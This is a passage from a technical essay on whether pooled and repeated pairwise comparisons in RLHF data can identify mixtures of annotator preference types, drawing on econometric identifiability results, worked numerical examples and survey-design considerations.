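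Dhawan and colleagues designed the example for a setting in which each comparison reveals the size of the utility gap as well as its direction. So pooled data couldn't separate these populations even if annotators reported exactly how much better B was. But the example needs three types that agree on everything except two responses. Such populations again form a set of measure zero, so the example doesn't show that typical three-type populations can't be recovered.

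Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) state in *MoPLEx* that k types are unidentifiable when each ranking covers at most 2k − 1 responses, so pairwise comparisons are insufficient for any k above 1. This is consistent with the theorem for two types. Their proposition is only that two different populations can produce the same data, which is a failure of strict identification that the theorem allows.

For k ≥ 3 types, counting equations shows that pairs alone can't generically identify the population when there are 2k responses or fewer. With more responses, there is no proof either way. Zhang and colleagues name the restriction to two types as a limitation of their work. Fang and colleagues, in their September 2026 survey, report the two-type theorem and say that many other questions about these mixtures are still open.

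The same method could in principle settle the question for three types, but the obstacle is the size of the computation. For two types and five responses, the Gröbner basis calculation used 25 symbols, including the true weights and shares. Three types and seven responses would need at least 46, and such calculations can become vastly harder with each added symbol. Extending the result to more responses looks more manageable. An eighth response would add three new weights, which enter the equations through seven quantities: the three weights, their three pairwise products and the product of all three. Comparing it with the first seven responses would give seven linear equations in those quantities. If those equations are independent, the main step left to prove is the seven-response case.

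Simulations give mixed evidence. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) tests an algorithm that fits several Bradley–Terry types to simulated pairwise data. The algorithm recovers the true parameters in most settings. It fails when there are many types with highly correlated utilities, and with any number of types when noise overwhelms the preferences. The successes are encouraging, because the algorithm would find the true parameters only by luck if many populations fitted the data equally well. But they don't rule out that a population the algorithm never tried would fit equally well.

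Li and colleagues had less success in their own simulation. They described each response by a list of scores, one for each type, and trained a small language model to sort comparisons by type. With three or four types, the model did no better than random guessing when given only pairs. Some errors are unavoidable because one comparison gives little information about the person who made it. With three equally common types whose firm preferences are independent, an analyst who knew the types exactly could still assign only 58% of comparisons correctly, versus 33% by guessing. But the trained model didn't beat guessing, so it probably hadn't found the types at all. The pairs may not have determined the types, or training may have failed even though they did.

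### Prompts with only a few responses

The theorem for two types needs all ten comparisons among the same five responses. In RLHF, annotators compare responses to the same prompt, and each prompt has its own responses with their own utilities. A dataset with 10,000 responses may therefore consist of 5,000 separate pairs.

Suppose there are M prompts with r responses each. The shares are the same for every prompt, so they add only k − 1 unknowns in total. But each prompt adds k(r − 1) unknown utilities and only r(r − 1)/2 equations:

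| Responses per prompt | New equations per prompt | New unknowns, two types | New unknowns, three types |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 4 | 6 | 6 | 9 |
| 5 | 10 | 8 | 12 |
| 7 | 21 | 12 | 18 |

With two types and two responses per prompt, 1,000 prompts give 1,000 equations for 2,001 unknowns, and 10,000 prompts give 10,000 equations for 20,001 unknowns, so adding prompts makes the shortage larger. With four responses per prompt, each prompt adds as many equations as unknowns, but the unknown share still leaves the system one equation short, however many prompts there are. With k types, each prompt needs at least 2k + 1 responses, the same number as before.

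The two preference datasets that Li and colleagues use both fall below this minimum. UltraFeedback has four responses per prompt and PERSONA has two.

Learning the shares from another source would not be enough to recover the two types' preferences from a two-response prompt. If the analyst knew that each type had a share of one half, a prompt on which 60% of annotators chose the detailed answer would still fit types that choose it 90% and 30% of the time, or 80% and 40%. A developer who collects five responses for a handful of prompts faces the same problem. Those prompts may reveal the shares and each type's preferences among those responses, but an ordinary two-response prompt still gives only one equation for two unknowns, the rates at which each type chooses a given answer.

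Even with five responses to every prompt, the analyst still has to match types across prompts. Suppose the analyst finds a 30% type and a 70% type on a prompt about cooking, and the same split on a prompt about tax. If there are only two types in the population, the 30% must be the same people both times. But if there could be four types, the cooking minority and the tax minority might barely overlap. With a 50/50 split, the analyst can't match the halves even when there are only two types, because swapping the two types' labels on one prompt leaves every pooled probability unchanged.

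The item-by-item theorem fits chatbot leaderboards better. Fang and colleagues explain that the items there are the language models, and users compare two models' answers to the same prompt. The same models appear across many prompts. Twenty models make 190 pairs, while two types would have only 39 unknowns. But the theorem requires each type to assign a model the same utility on every prompt. If one model is better at programming and another at conversation, a population with identical tastes could look like two types because users ask two kinds of question.

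For RLHF data with two responses per prompt, the analyst has to assume some connection between a person's preferences on different prompts. One option is to describe every response by the same features and give each type fixed coefficients on those features, so that a new prompt adds an equation but no unknowns.

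## What do features of the responses add, and why do opposite tastes cancel?

Describing every response by the same features removes the shortage of equations. Write x for the difference between two responses' feature vectors, A's minus B's, and β_k for the taste coefficients of type k. A randomly chosen annotator then picks A with probability

P(x) = Σ_k π_k σ(β_k·x).

Li, Zhang and Bing (2026) describe RLHF this way in *Nonparametric Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Mixtures of Logistic Regressions*, using features that a pretrained network computes from the prompt and response together. With two types and 20 features, the model has 41 unknowns (40 coefficients and one share), regardless of the number of prompts. Without features, it had 2,001 unknowns for 1,000 prompts with two responses each.

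But if some people want exactly the opposite of what others want, their answers cancel in the pooled data, and more prompts can't recover the lost information.

### How the choice curve reveals tastes

Suppose length is the only feature, so that x is how much longer A is than B. With unlimited data, we could draw P(x) as a curve. A single type produces a logistic curve, which is steeper the more people care about length, and a mixed population produces an average of such curves. In *The Random Coefficients Logit Model Is Identified*, Bajari, Fox and colleagues (2009) showed how to recover the distribution of β from the shape of a choice curve.

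Their method uses pairs that barely differ, where x is close to zero. The slope of the curve there is the average β times the slope of σ at zero, which is 1/4, so four times the curve's slope gives the average taste. By the chain rule, each further derivative adds a factor of β, so the third derivative of P at zero is the third derivative of σ at zero times the average of β³, and so on. These averages are the moments of the distribution. With several features, mixed derivatives give cross moments such as the average of β₁β₂, from which we would learn whether people who like long answers also like formal ones. The full list of moments determines the distribution if the moments don't grow too fast, as is the case for normal distributions and any population with bounded coefficients.

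Economists had used mixed logit for thirty years without a proof of this kind. As Fox, Kim and colleagues (2011) stress in the published version, *The random coefficients logit model is identified*, the proof needs only slight variation in the features. But the method divides by the derivatives of σ at zero, so it works only if none of them is zero. Bajari and colleagues prove that the corresponding derivatives are never zero when people choose from three or more options, whereas with two options every even derivative is zero.

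Expanding the curve for one feature shows what goes missing. Writing E for the average over the population,

P(x) = 1/2 + E[β]·x/4 − E[β³]·x³/48 + E[β⁵]·x⁵/480 − …

There is no x² term, so we can't calculate the average of β² from the comparisons, and we need that average to measure how much people differ. With two features there is no x₁x₂ term either, so we can't calculate the average of β₁β₂.

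Apart from the constant one half, the curve's expansion has only odd powers whatever the noise looks like, not just under the logistic formula. Which response we call A is arbitrary, and if we swap the names, x becomes −x and P(x) becomes 1 − P(x). The curve must therefore be as far above one half at x as it is below one half at −x, which rules out the other even powers.

### When 70% want one thing and 30% want the reverse

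Suppose 70% of annotators have tastes β and 30% have tastes −β. Because σ(−t) = 1 − σ(t), the pooled probability is

0.7σ(β·x) + 0.3σ(−β·x) = 0.3 + 0.4σ(β·x).

Suppose instead that 40% have tastes β and the other 60% are indifferent, choosing each response half the time. The pooled probability is 0.4σ(β·x) + 0.6 × 0.5, which is also 0.3 + 0.4σ(β·x).

We can check this for a pair with β·x = 2, where σ(2) is 0.881 and σ(−2) is 0.119. The first population picks A with probability 0.7 × 0.881 + 0.3 × 0.119 = 0.652, and the second with probability 0.4 × 0.881 + 0.3 = 0.652. The two probabilities are equal for every x, so even a million prompts would not distinguish the populations.

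A developer should treat the two populations very differently, because giving everyone the response that β favours lets down 30% of people in the first and nobody in the second. The same data also fit populations in between, such as 50% with β, 10% with −β and 40% indifferent. The data determine only the difference between the shares with β and −β, here 40 percentage points, so the share with −β could be anywhere from 0 to 30%. The people who look indifferent could also be split equally between some other taste γ and its opposite −γ, which cancel in the same way.

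### Assuming the problem away

For two options, Bajari and colleagues repair the proof by assuming that a person's coefficients are statistically independent, so knowing someone's taste for length doesn't help predict their taste for formality. Then E[β₁β₂²] = E[β₁] × E[β₂²]. We can recover the left-hand side from the comparisons, because it is a third-order moment, and we can recover E[β₁] too. Dividing the left-hand side by E[β₁] gives the missing E[β₂²].

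The algebra is right, provided there are at least two features and the average it divides by isn't zero. But I think independence is a poor assumption for anyone looking for types, because a type is a set of tastes that go together. If 70% of people want long, formal answers and 30% want short, casual ones, we can infer from someone's taste for long answers that they also like formal ones, but a model that assumes independence excludes populations like this.

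An analyst who assumed independence anyway would get a definite answer, and a wrong one. Let each coefficient be 1 or −1, and consider this population:

| | Formal | Casual |
|---|---|---|
| Long | 49% | 21% |
| Short | 21% | 9% |

The two tastes are independent here, since 70% of people like length whether or not they like formality, and 70% like formality whether or not they like length. The two groups of 21% have exactly opposite tastes, so together they add a constant 0.21 to every probability. The 49% and 9% groups are also opposites, and together they add 0.09 + 0.4σ(x₁ + x₂). The total is 0.3 + 0.4σ(x₁ + x₂), the same as the original 70% and 30% groups would produce. The model would therefore fit perfectly, but the analyst would report that 42% of people have mixed tastes when nobody does.

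Applied economists more often assume that tastes follow a normal distribution. For a normal distribution with mean μ and variance s², the average of β³ is μ³ + 3μs², so the first and third derivatives of the curve are enough to calculate s². If 70% have a coefficient of 1 and 30% have −1, this calculation gives a variance of 0.28, but the true variance is 0.84. If 40% had a coefficient of 1 and the rest were indifferent, the calculation would still give 0.28, but the true variance would be 0.24. The estimate is the same in both cases because it depends on the assumed normal distribution. If the mean is zero, every comparison splits evenly whatever the variance, so the variance can't be estimated even with the normal assumption. Ichimura and Thompson (1993), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of a Binary Choice Model with Random Coefficients*, advise caution about correlations between tastes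 estimated this way, because the choices don't identify them unless the analyst assumes a distribution.

### A direction on which everyone agrees

*Nonparametric Estimation in Random Coefficients Binary Choice Models* (Gautier and Kitamura, 2011) splits f(b), the density of people with tastes b, into an odd part, [f(b) − f(−b)]/2, and an even part, [f(b) + f(−b)]/2. The even part adds one half to every choice probability, whatever its shape, so pooled choices between two options depend only on the odd part.

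The same arithmetic works with shares in place of densities:

| Share with β | Share with −β | Indifferent | Odd part at β | Even part at β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 30% | 0% | 20% | 50% |
| 50% | 10% | 40% | 20% | 30% |
| 40% | 0% | 60% | 20% | 20% |

With a finite number of types, an exact opposite pair is a coincidence, like the measure-zero exceptions to the theorem about two types. But when tastes vary continuously, opposites are hard to avoid. For instance, a normal distribution puts some people near every β, and therefore also near −β. We can then take equal numbers of people from near two opposite points and move them symmetrically to near γ and −γ, without changing any choice probability. Ichimura and Thompson use this construction to prove that binary choices can't identify a distribution of tastes whose density stays above some positive level in every direction.

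Their remedy is to require that all tastes lie in one half-space, which means that some direction c in feature space has c·β > 0 for every person. Moving a response in that direction is a change everybody would welcome, perhaps fewer factual errors. If everyone puts a positive weight on accuracy, the population can't contain both β and −β, because one of the two would have a negative weight on accuracy. Ichimura and Thompson's 1993 version fixes one coefficient at 1 for everybody, so the analyst has to know its sign. Their 1998 version shows that any half-space is sufficient.

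The analyst doesn't need to know which direction it is, and it may combine several features. Suppose some people have coefficients of 3 on length and −1 on formality, and others have −1 on length and 3 on formality. The two groups disagree about both features, but both prefer a response that is one unit longer and one unit more formal, since each group's coefficients sum to 2.

When the condition holds, the density is twice the odd part wherever the odd part is positive, and zero everywhere else. Gautier and Kitamura point out that this makes the condition testable. Their model has no indifferent people, so the recovered shares should sum to one. In the example, doubling the 20% gives only 40%, so the condition fails. The other 60% are people whose answers cancel out, either because they are indifferent or because they are evenly split between opposite tastes. As a result, the curve flattens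 out at 70% as β·x grows instead of approaching 100%.

The half-space condition is stricter than necessary. Gaillac and Gautier (2021) explain in *Nonparametric Classes for Identification in Random Coefficients Models* that it's enough if no taste and its exact opposite both occur in the population. For example, three types could have coefficients on length and formality of (2, 0), (−1, 2) and (−1, −2). The three vectors sum to zero, so no change to a response can please all three types. But no two vectors are opposites, so the types' answers don't cancel.

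### Recovering a finite set of types

With finitely many types and logistic noise, recovery is possible if no two types are opposites and no type is indifferent. Li, Zhang and Bing impose both conditions and also require the feature differences to cover at least a small ball around zero. We can see why these conditions are enough by following the odd moments.

Pick a direction in feature space, such as one unit longer and half a unit more formal. Each type then has a score b, the utility it attaches to a step in that direction. If no types are opposite or indifferent, almost any direction gives every type a nonzero score, with no two scores of the same size. The odd derivatives of the choice curve along this direction give the average of b, b³, b⁵ and so on. Suppose 60% of people have a score of 2 and 40% have a score of −1. The averages are:

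| Power of b | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.8 | 4.4 | 18.8 | 76.4 |

An analyst who sees only the averages can work out each type's score and share. The ratio of each average to the one before goes from 5.5 to 4.3 to 4.1, approaching 4. High powers magnify the largest score, so its square must be 4 and its size 2. The averages are positive at high powers, so the score is 2 and not −2. Dividing the last average, 76.4, by 2⁷ gives 0.597, and higher powers would give a result closer to 0.6, the share of that type. Subtracting this type's contribution from each average leaves −0.4, so the other 40% of people have a score of −1.

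Repeating this in other directions gives the rest of the coefficients. If we tilt the direction slightly, each type's score changes only slightly, so we can track which score belongs to which type. The method fails for two types with opposite tastes, because their scores have the same size in every direction and the averages contain only the difference between their shares.

The analyst doesn't have to know the number of types in advance or assume that no two types have opposite tastes. In this example, the shares found are 60% and 40%, which add up to the whole population, so there can't be a hidden pair of types whose answers cancel.

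This argument assumes unlimited data, and a seventh derivative can't be estimated reliably from a few thousand clicks. Nearly opposite types are also a problem in practice. If 70% of people have tastes β and 30% have −0.9β, the population is identified, but its choice probabilities are always within about 0.7 percentage points of those of a population with 40% at β and 60% indifferent. With 10,000 answers to a single comparison, the margin of error is larger than that. Li, Zhang and Bing allow types to be arbitrarily close to opposite, but say their guarantees may get worse as the types approach that point.

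Lower-order moments are enough under a stronger condition. Auder, Gassiat and Loum (2018), in *Least squares moment identification of binary regression mixtures models*, average the features, and products of two or three features, over the cases where the answer was yes. They assume that the features are normally distributed and that the types' coefficient vectors are linearly independent, so that no type's tastes are a weighted sum of the others'. Their proof covers normal noise, and other noise, including logistic, if the coefficients are small. Numerical checks suggest that, for logistic noise, coefficient vectors of length up to at least 8 are small enough.

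Linear independence requires at least as many features as types, a requirement that is easy to meet when a language model's embedding has thousands of dimensions. Linear independence also guarantees a direction of agreement, because we can always solve the equations c·β_k = 1 for all the types at once. So a few types described by thousands of features will usually satisfy the half-space condition, even if nobody can interpret the direction.

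The cancellation also affects a standard way of finding the important directions in feature space, which is to average the products of pairs of features, weighted by the answers. In *Learning Mixtures of Linear Classifiers*, Sun, Ioannidis and Montanari (2013) prove that this method fails for logistic types when the features are centred at zero, as feature differences are when A and B are in random order. They get around this by "mirroring", which means estimating an average taste and then replacing each answer with whether it agreed with that taste. Swapping the names of A and B doesn't change whether an annotator agreed, so the weighted averages now carry information. If the types' coefficient vectors are linearly independent, this gives the space they span. With two types and 100 features, it narrows the search from 100 dimensions to a plane.

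### A bonus that everyone values

In economics, the direction people agree on is often price, since nearly everyone prefers to pay less. Gu and Koenker (2020), in *Nonparametric Maximum Likelihood Methods for Binary Response Models with Random Coefficients*, study how commuters in the Washington DC area choose to travel. They set the effect of price to 1 for everyone and measure all other tastes relative to it.

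The equivalent for annotators would be a bonus for choosing response A, worth the same known amount v to everyone. A person with tastes β then picks A with probability σ(β·x + v). Take the pair with β·x = 2 again, and let v be 1. If 70% of annotators have tastes β and 30% have −β, A wins with probability 0.7σ(3) + 0.3σ(−1), or 75%. If 40% have tastes β and 60% are indifferent, A wins with probability 0.4σ(3) + 0.6σ(1), or 82%. Without the bonus, A won with probability 65% in both cases.

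The bonus works because it acts as an extra feature with a coefficient of 1 for everyone. The two camps now have tastes (β, 1) and (−β, 1), which are no longer opposites. In the derivative method, the bonus moves the starting point from the middle of the logistic curve, where the second derivative is zero, to a point where it is nonzero.

Differences in the content of responses can replace payments. Paying people to choose a response they like less would be a strange way to collect feedback, and the money would matter more to some than to others. If one unit of accuracy is worth 1 to everybody, then making A one unit more accurate than B gives the same 75% and 82%. The analyst doesn't need to know the value of accuracy beforehand, provided that accuracy and the disputed features vary separately across many pairs.

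If some people prefer longer answers and others prefer shorter ones, their tastes cancel in pairs of answers that differ only in length, which are the pairs a careful researcher might write to study length. The survey therefore also needs pairs in which the longer answer is more accurate and pairs in which it is less accurate.

### Do the assumptions hold for text?

The results for finite types that assume logistic noise depend heavily on that assumption. The formula 0.3 + 0.4σ(β·x) also describes a population in which everyone has tastes β but clicks at random 60% of the time, out of boredom or haste. An analyst who assumes logistic noise has to attribute the flattened curve to groups of people who are indifferent or have opposite tastes, when the annotators may have just been tired.

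Relaxing this assumption requires other assumptions. Allen and Rehbeck (2020) explain in *Identification of Random Coefficient Latent Utility Models* that earlier proofs for discrete choice either assumed a known form of noise or needed a feature that varies without limit. Gautier and Kitamura allow unknown noise, but their features must range over the whole space, and no text is infinitely long or formal. Allen and Rehbeck avoid both requirements by assuming that tastes are independent of the noise, which might fail if the annotators who like long answers also read more carefully. For linearly independent types, Auder and colleagues can recover the shape of the noise along with the tastes. None of these results removes the cancellation, which happens with any noise that is symmetric between A and B.

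The features also have to vary enough. Many are yes-or-no, such as whether a response contains code or refuses the request. With only one such feature, x can only be −1, 0 or 1. The probability at 0 is one half, and the probability at −1 follows from the one at 1, so the whole dataset gives only a single percentage. Auder and colleagues give conditions under which a mixture of continuous and categorical features is enough, and Gaillac and Gautier show that features may cover a limited range if the distribution of tastes is smooth enough.

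Embeddings vary almost continuously, but it is harder to establish that they capture what people care about. If they miss an important property, its effect ends up in the noise, which then no longer has the assumed shape. If the missing property is correlated with a measured one, the model attributes its effect to the measured one. For example, longer answers tend to contain more facts, so people who want facts could appear to want length.

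Utility must also be a weighted sum of the features. If length itself is the only feature, people who like longer responses must always prefer the longer one, which is unrealistic. A more realistic model gives each person an ideal length a and lets their utility fall with the square of the distance from it, as −k(length − a)². Multiplied out, this is a weighted sum of length and length squared, and everyone's weight on length squared is negative (−k). So people who want 100 words and people who want 500 don't have opposite weights, although they would if we described the first group as liking brevity and the second as liking detail. With enough different lengths in the data, their choices don't cancel. Whether two groups count as opposites can therefore depend on how the analyst describes the responses.

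Finally, all these results assume that a person's tastes are independent of the features of the pairs they judge. This assumption is doubtful on a public leaderboard, because users choose their own prompts. Programmers ask about code, so they judge most of the pairs of answers about code, and the mixture of types changes from one part of the data to another. A company that pays annotators can avoid this by assigning prompts at random.

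Random assignment doesn't help if the same person wants different things on different prompts. Suppose everyone likes detail on technical questions, which make up 70% of the prompts, and brevity on the rest, which are simple questions. If length is the only feature and varies in the same way on both kinds of prompt, the pooled curve is again 0.3 + 0.4σ(β·x), although there is only one type of person. A feature that combines length with the kind of question would remove the confusion, but the analyst has to think of including it.

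## How many comparisons must each annotator give?

Two answers from each annotator show how much of the disagreement is lasting, and three are enough to recover two types. For more types, the number needed depends heavily on the questions. Recovering eight types takes 15 answers per annotator if everyone answers the same either-or question repeatedly, but seven are almost always enough if everyone answers the same set of different questions. In every case, the analyst needs to know which answers came from the same annotator.

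A second answer from each annotator separates populations that pooled data can't. In the previous section, opposite tastes, indifference and random clicks could each explain why annotators chose A 65% of the time on a pair with β·x = 2. If we ask each annotator the same question twice, 55% choose A both times in the population with opposite tastes, 46% in the one with indifferent people and 43% in the one with random clicks. The last figure assumes that random clicks occur independently across answers. If instead 60% of annotators click at random on every question, their answers can't be distinguished from those of indifferent people.

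### Two answers: how much disagreement is lasting?

Saravanan, Salla and Kota, whose advice on noise and lasting splits came up at the start, work out what a second answer adds without assuming the logistic formula or a finite number of types. In the model of Saravanan and colleagues, a person asked to compare A with B may prefer A, prefer B or have no preference. Someone with no preference who has to choose anyway tosses a fair coin. Score a preference for A as 1, a preference for B as −1 and no preference as 0, and let m be a person's average score on the question. Three numbers then describe the population:

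- μ is the average of m, which measures how far the population leans towards A.
- τ is the variance of m across people, which measures lasting disagreement.
- α is how often people have no preference.

Pooled comparisons determine only μ, because A wins with probability (1 + μ)/2. For a given μ, α can be anything from 0 to 1 − |μ|, and τ can then be anything from 0 to 1 − α − μ². In the opening example, where 60% chose the detailed answer, μ is 0.2, so up to 80% of the choices could be coin tosses. If none are, τ could be anything from 0, where everyone is alike, to 0.96, where 60% of annotators always choose the detailed answer and 40% never do.

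Now suppose each person answers twice, and the two answers are independent given that person's tastes. The product of the two scores is 1 if the answers agree and −1 if they don't. Its average is m² for one person and μ² + τ for the whole population. We know μ from the single answers, so we can subtract μ² to get τ, which is the covariance of the two scores.

A simpler way to calculate τ is to take the rate at which two different people disagree, subtract the rate at which one person contradicts their own earlier answer, and double the result. If everybody picks the detailed answer 60% of the time, both rates are 48% and τ is zero. If half the population picks it 90% of the time and half picks it 30% of the time, two different people still disagree 48% of the time, but one person contradicts themselves only 30% of the time on average. The gap is 18 percentage points, so τ is 0.36.

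Repeating the question doesn't reveal α, because someone who has no preference and tosses a coin gives the same answers as someone whose preferences waver evenly between A and B. A "no preference" button reveals α but not τ, so a developer who wants to know both needs to add the button and repeat the question.

The fair coin is also a generous assumption. If people with no preference tend to pick the longer response, pooled comparisons can't even determine μ. Annotators might pick the longer, more detailed answer 60% of the time overall because half of them have no preference and pick it 70% of the time, while the other half are evenly split.

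Saravanan and colleagues turn their advice to developers into a rule by setting one threshold for τ and another for α. Under this rule, developers ask further questions before personalizing if both values are above their thresholds. The paper also proves how much data is enough to apply the rule correctly. For one question, if the true values are at least 0.1 from their thresholds, about 15,300 pairs of repeated answers, 61,300 single answers and 960 answers with the button are enough for a 95% chance of applying the rule correctly. Far fewer may be needed in practice.

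Their simulation used much less data, with 360 questions split equally into three groups. One group had τ at 0.35, one had α at 0.35, and all other values of τ and α were 0.02. Both thresholds were 0.15. The pooled percentages were the same in each group, so a rule that used only pooled answers did little better than guessing. Collecting up to 64 repeated pairs per question picked out the questions with lasting disagreement, and adding the button picked out those where people had no preference. Recovering all three groups required both. Even then, with 64 pairs the estimate of τ has a standard error of about 0.12, so roughly one in seven questions from the group with neither problem should still land above the threshold for τ. The simulated annotators also followed the model exactly, so the test checks the algebra but provides little evidence about how people behave.

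Annotators who consistently interpret the instructions differently will also disagree in a lasting way, so a large τ does not prove that people want different things from a chatbot.

### People remember their earlier answers

The calculation of τ fails if annotators remember their answers and repeat them. Schwarz, Revilla and Weber (2020), in *Memory Effects in Repeated Survey Questions*, tested this in a web survey run in a laboratory. They repeated an early question at the end, after an average of 127 other questions and about 20 minutes. When they asked respondents to reproduce their first answer, 60% got it right. They attribute 17% to memory and the rest to respondents working out or guessing what they had said. Longer gaps within the survey didn't reduce recall. Neither did a one-minute task designed to interfere with memory, in which respondents judged whether sentences were grammatical.

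Those were ordinary survey questions, and annotators may remember comparisons of long texts better or worse. But even modest copying can make one type look like more than one. Suppose there is only one type, which picks the detailed answer 60% of the time, and 17% of annotators repeat their first answer. An annotator's two answers then conflict 40% of the time instead of 48%, and τ appears to be 0.16. That is above the simulation's threshold of 0.15, so the developer would personalize the model for groups that don't exist. More annotators wouldn't help, because someone who copies a random first answer looks the same as someone with a firm preference.

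One remedy is to wait longer before repeating a question. Schwarz and colleagues describe a 1990 Dutch study by van Meurs and Saris, which estimated that memory effects disappeared after 24 minutes if the questions in between were on similar topics and after 80 minutes if they weren't. The estimate excluded people who had given extreme answers, who were more likely to remember them. A gap of several days is safer, but if it is too long, people's preferences may change. The other remedy is to ask different questions instead of exact repeats, which has further advantages.

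### Three answers: recovering two types

If memory isn't a problem, a third answer is enough to recover two types. Suppose 60% of annotators belong to a type that picks the detailed answer 90% of the time, and 40% belong to a type that picks it 20% of the time. Each annotator answers three times. The analyst can then observe how often a person picks the detailed answer every time:

- once: 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.62
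- twice out of two: 0.6 × 0.9² + 0.4 × 0.2² = 0.502
- three times out of three: 0.6 × 0.9³ + 0.4 × 0.2³ = 0.4406

These are the first three moments of the types' rates, meaning the population averages of x, x² and x³, where x is a person's rate of picking the detailed answer. To work backwards, note that any two rates are the roots of some quadratic equation, x² = sx − t, where s is their sum and t their product. Multiplying by x gives x³ = sx² − tx. Both equations hold for each type, so they also hold for the population averages:

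0.502 = 0.62s − t

0.4406 = 0.502s − 0.62t

The solution is s = 1.1 and t = 0.18. The rates are therefore the roots of x² − 1.1x + 0.18 = 0, which are 0.9 and 0.2. The share π of the type with the higher rate satisfies 0.9π + 0.2(1 − π) = 0.62, so π is 60%.

With only two answers per person, the analyst has the first equation but not the second, and many populations fit:

| Population | Detailed once | Twice out of two | Three out of three |
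|---|---|---|---|
| 60% with a rate of 90%, 40% with 20% | 62.0% | 50.2% | 44.1% |
| 50% with a rate of 96.3%, 50% with 27.7% | 62.0% | 50.2% | 45.7% |
| 67.1% with a rate of 86%, 32.9% with 13% | 62.0% | 50.2% | 42.8% |

The third answer is enough in principle to tell these populations apart, but they differ by only a point or two in the last column, so in practice this takes thousands of annotators.

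The calculation also assumes at most two types. Three types can produce the same figures of 62%, 50.2% and 44.1% if 37.4% of the population always pick the detailed answer, 15.3% never do, and the remaining 47.3% pick it 52% of the time. A developer who assumed two types would conclude that everyone leans one way or the other, when almost half the population has hardly any preference.

A fourth answer rules this out. With it, the analyst can calculate the average of x⁴, and therefore of (x² − 1.1x + 0.18)². For the two-type population, this second average is zero. A square is never negative, so however many types a population has, the average can be zero only if everyone's rate is 0.9 or 0.2, the roots of the quadratic.

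### Repeating one question for more types

With k types there are k rates and k − 1 free shares, or 2k − 1 unknowns. If each person answers the same either-or question n times, the order of their answers carries no information, only the number of times they picked the detailed answer. Across the population, these counts give n independent figures. The analyst therefore needs at least 2k − 1 answers from each person, and Teicher proved in 1963 that this many are enough.

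Vandermeulen and Scott (2015), in *On The Identifiability of Mixture Models from Grouped Samples*, extend the rule to answers of any kind, including ratings and free text. The rule requires only that each person's answers are independent draws from their type's distribution. With 2k − 1 answers per person, no other population with k types or fewer fits the data. They also show that, for every k, 2k − 2 answers fail to identify some population. Excluding populations with more than k types as well takes 2k answers, which matches the four needed for two types.

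Questions with more than two possible answers can need fewer repeats. Vandermeulen and Saitenmacher (2022), in *Generalized Identifiability Bounds for Mixture Models with Grouped Samples*, describe each type by its distribution over the possible answers. Suppose that any d of these distributions are linearly independent, so that within any group of d types, no type's distribution is a weighted sum of the others'. Then n answers per person identify k types whenever

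(d − 1)n ≥ 2k − 1.

Equivalently, n must be at least (2k − 1)/(d − 1). If n is smaller, some population with the same degree of independence isn't identified, so nobody can improve the rule without further assumptions.

For an either-or question, d is 2 and the rule gives 2k − 1 again. The answer distributions of two types with different rates are linearly independent, but those of three types never are, because each has only two entries. A "no preference" button adds a third entry, and if that raises d to 3, eight types need eight answers instead of 15. On an eight-step scale like the one Anthropic used in its early work, d can be as high as 8, and three answers can then be enough for up to eight types. This suggests that a developer who keeps only which response won may be discarding information needed to find the types.

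The types' distributions are almost certain to be linearly independent if we draw them at random, provided there are at least as many possible answers as types. Real types' distributions may not be independent. For example, if "much better" and "slightly better" split in the same proportions for every type, the extra steps on the scale don't help distinguish the types.

Ritchie, Vandermeulen and Scott (2020), in *Consistent Estimation of Identifiable Nonparametric Mixture Models from Grouped Observations*, consider 2k − 1 probably pessimistic in practice. Two answers suffice under a condition they call joint irreducibility, which holds, for instance, if each type gives some answer that no other type ever gives. This is plausible for documents on different topics, where certain words may appear in only one topic. The condition doesn't help with logistic types choosing from a fixed list of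 answers, because each type gives every answer at least occasionally. For a repeated either-or question, counting the unknowns shows that 2k − 1 answers are needed.

### Asking different questions

Different questions avoid the memory problem, and they also need fewer answers when there are many types. Suppose the same two types, with shares of 60% and 40%, answer three questions once each:

| Question | 60% type | 40% type | Everyone |
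|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed over short | 90% | 20% | 62% |
| Formal over casual | 80% | 30% | 60% |
| With examples over without | 30% | 70% | 46% |

Annotators who pick the detailed answer are more likely to pick the formal one. Annotators pick both 45.6% of the time, but would do so 62% × 60% = 37.2% of the time if the two choices were independent. The difference, 0.084, is the covariance of the two answers. It equals the product of the two types' shares, 0.6 × 0.4, and the gaps between the types on the two questions, 0.7 × 0.5. The covariance of detail with examples is −0.0672, and that of formality with examples is −0.048.

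Now multiply the two covariances that involve detail and divide by the third:

0.084 × (−0.0672) / (−0.048) = 0.1176.

The gaps for formality and examples cancel, leaving 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.7² = 0.1176, which is the variance of the types' rates on the detail question. Without the other two questions, the analyst could get this variance only by asking the detail question twice (0.502 − 0.62² is also 0.1176). The rate at which people pick the first option on all three questions then determines the shares, much as the third answer did before.

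The method fails if the two types have the same probability of choosing the first option in one of the questions. Two of the covariances are then zero, and the method would have to divide by them. Such ties occur only on a set of parameter values with measure zero, so the types are generically but not strictly identified.

For more types, *Identifiability of parameters in latent structure models with many observed variables* (Allman, Matias and Rhodes, 2009) relies on a theorem that Joseph Kruskal published in 1977. The theorem applies to three questions that everybody answers, each with any number of possible answers. For each question, d is the largest number such that any d types have linearly independent answer distributions. If the three values of d add up to at least 2k + 2, the answers identify all k types. With three either-or questions, each d is at most 2, so the sum is at most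 6 and the theorem covers only two types.

To reach larger numbers, Allman and colleagues bundle questions together. Two either-or questions have four combinations of answers, so the analyst can treat the pair as one question with four possible answers. Five questions make two such pairs and one left over. With four types, the values of d are typically 4, 4 and 2, which add up to 10, exactly the required 2 × 4 + 2. Seven questions make two bundles of three, with eight combinations each, and one question left over. The values are then 8, 8 and 2, enough for eight types. In general, k types are generically identified if everyone answers

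2⌈log₂ k⌉ + 1

different questions, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up to a whole number. Doubling the number of types adds only two questions, but roughly doubles the number of times a developer would have to repeat a single question.

| Types | Same question, A or B | Same question, with a "no preference" option | Different questions, A or B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| 4 | 7 | 4 | 5 |
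| 5 | 9 | 5 | 7 |
| 6 | 11 | 6 | 7 |
| 7 | 13 | 7 | 7 |
| 8 | 15 | 8 | 7 |

The "no preference" column assumes that any three types have linearly independent answer distributions. If there are only two types, it assumes that their two distributions are linearly independent. The last column allows exceptions of measure zero.

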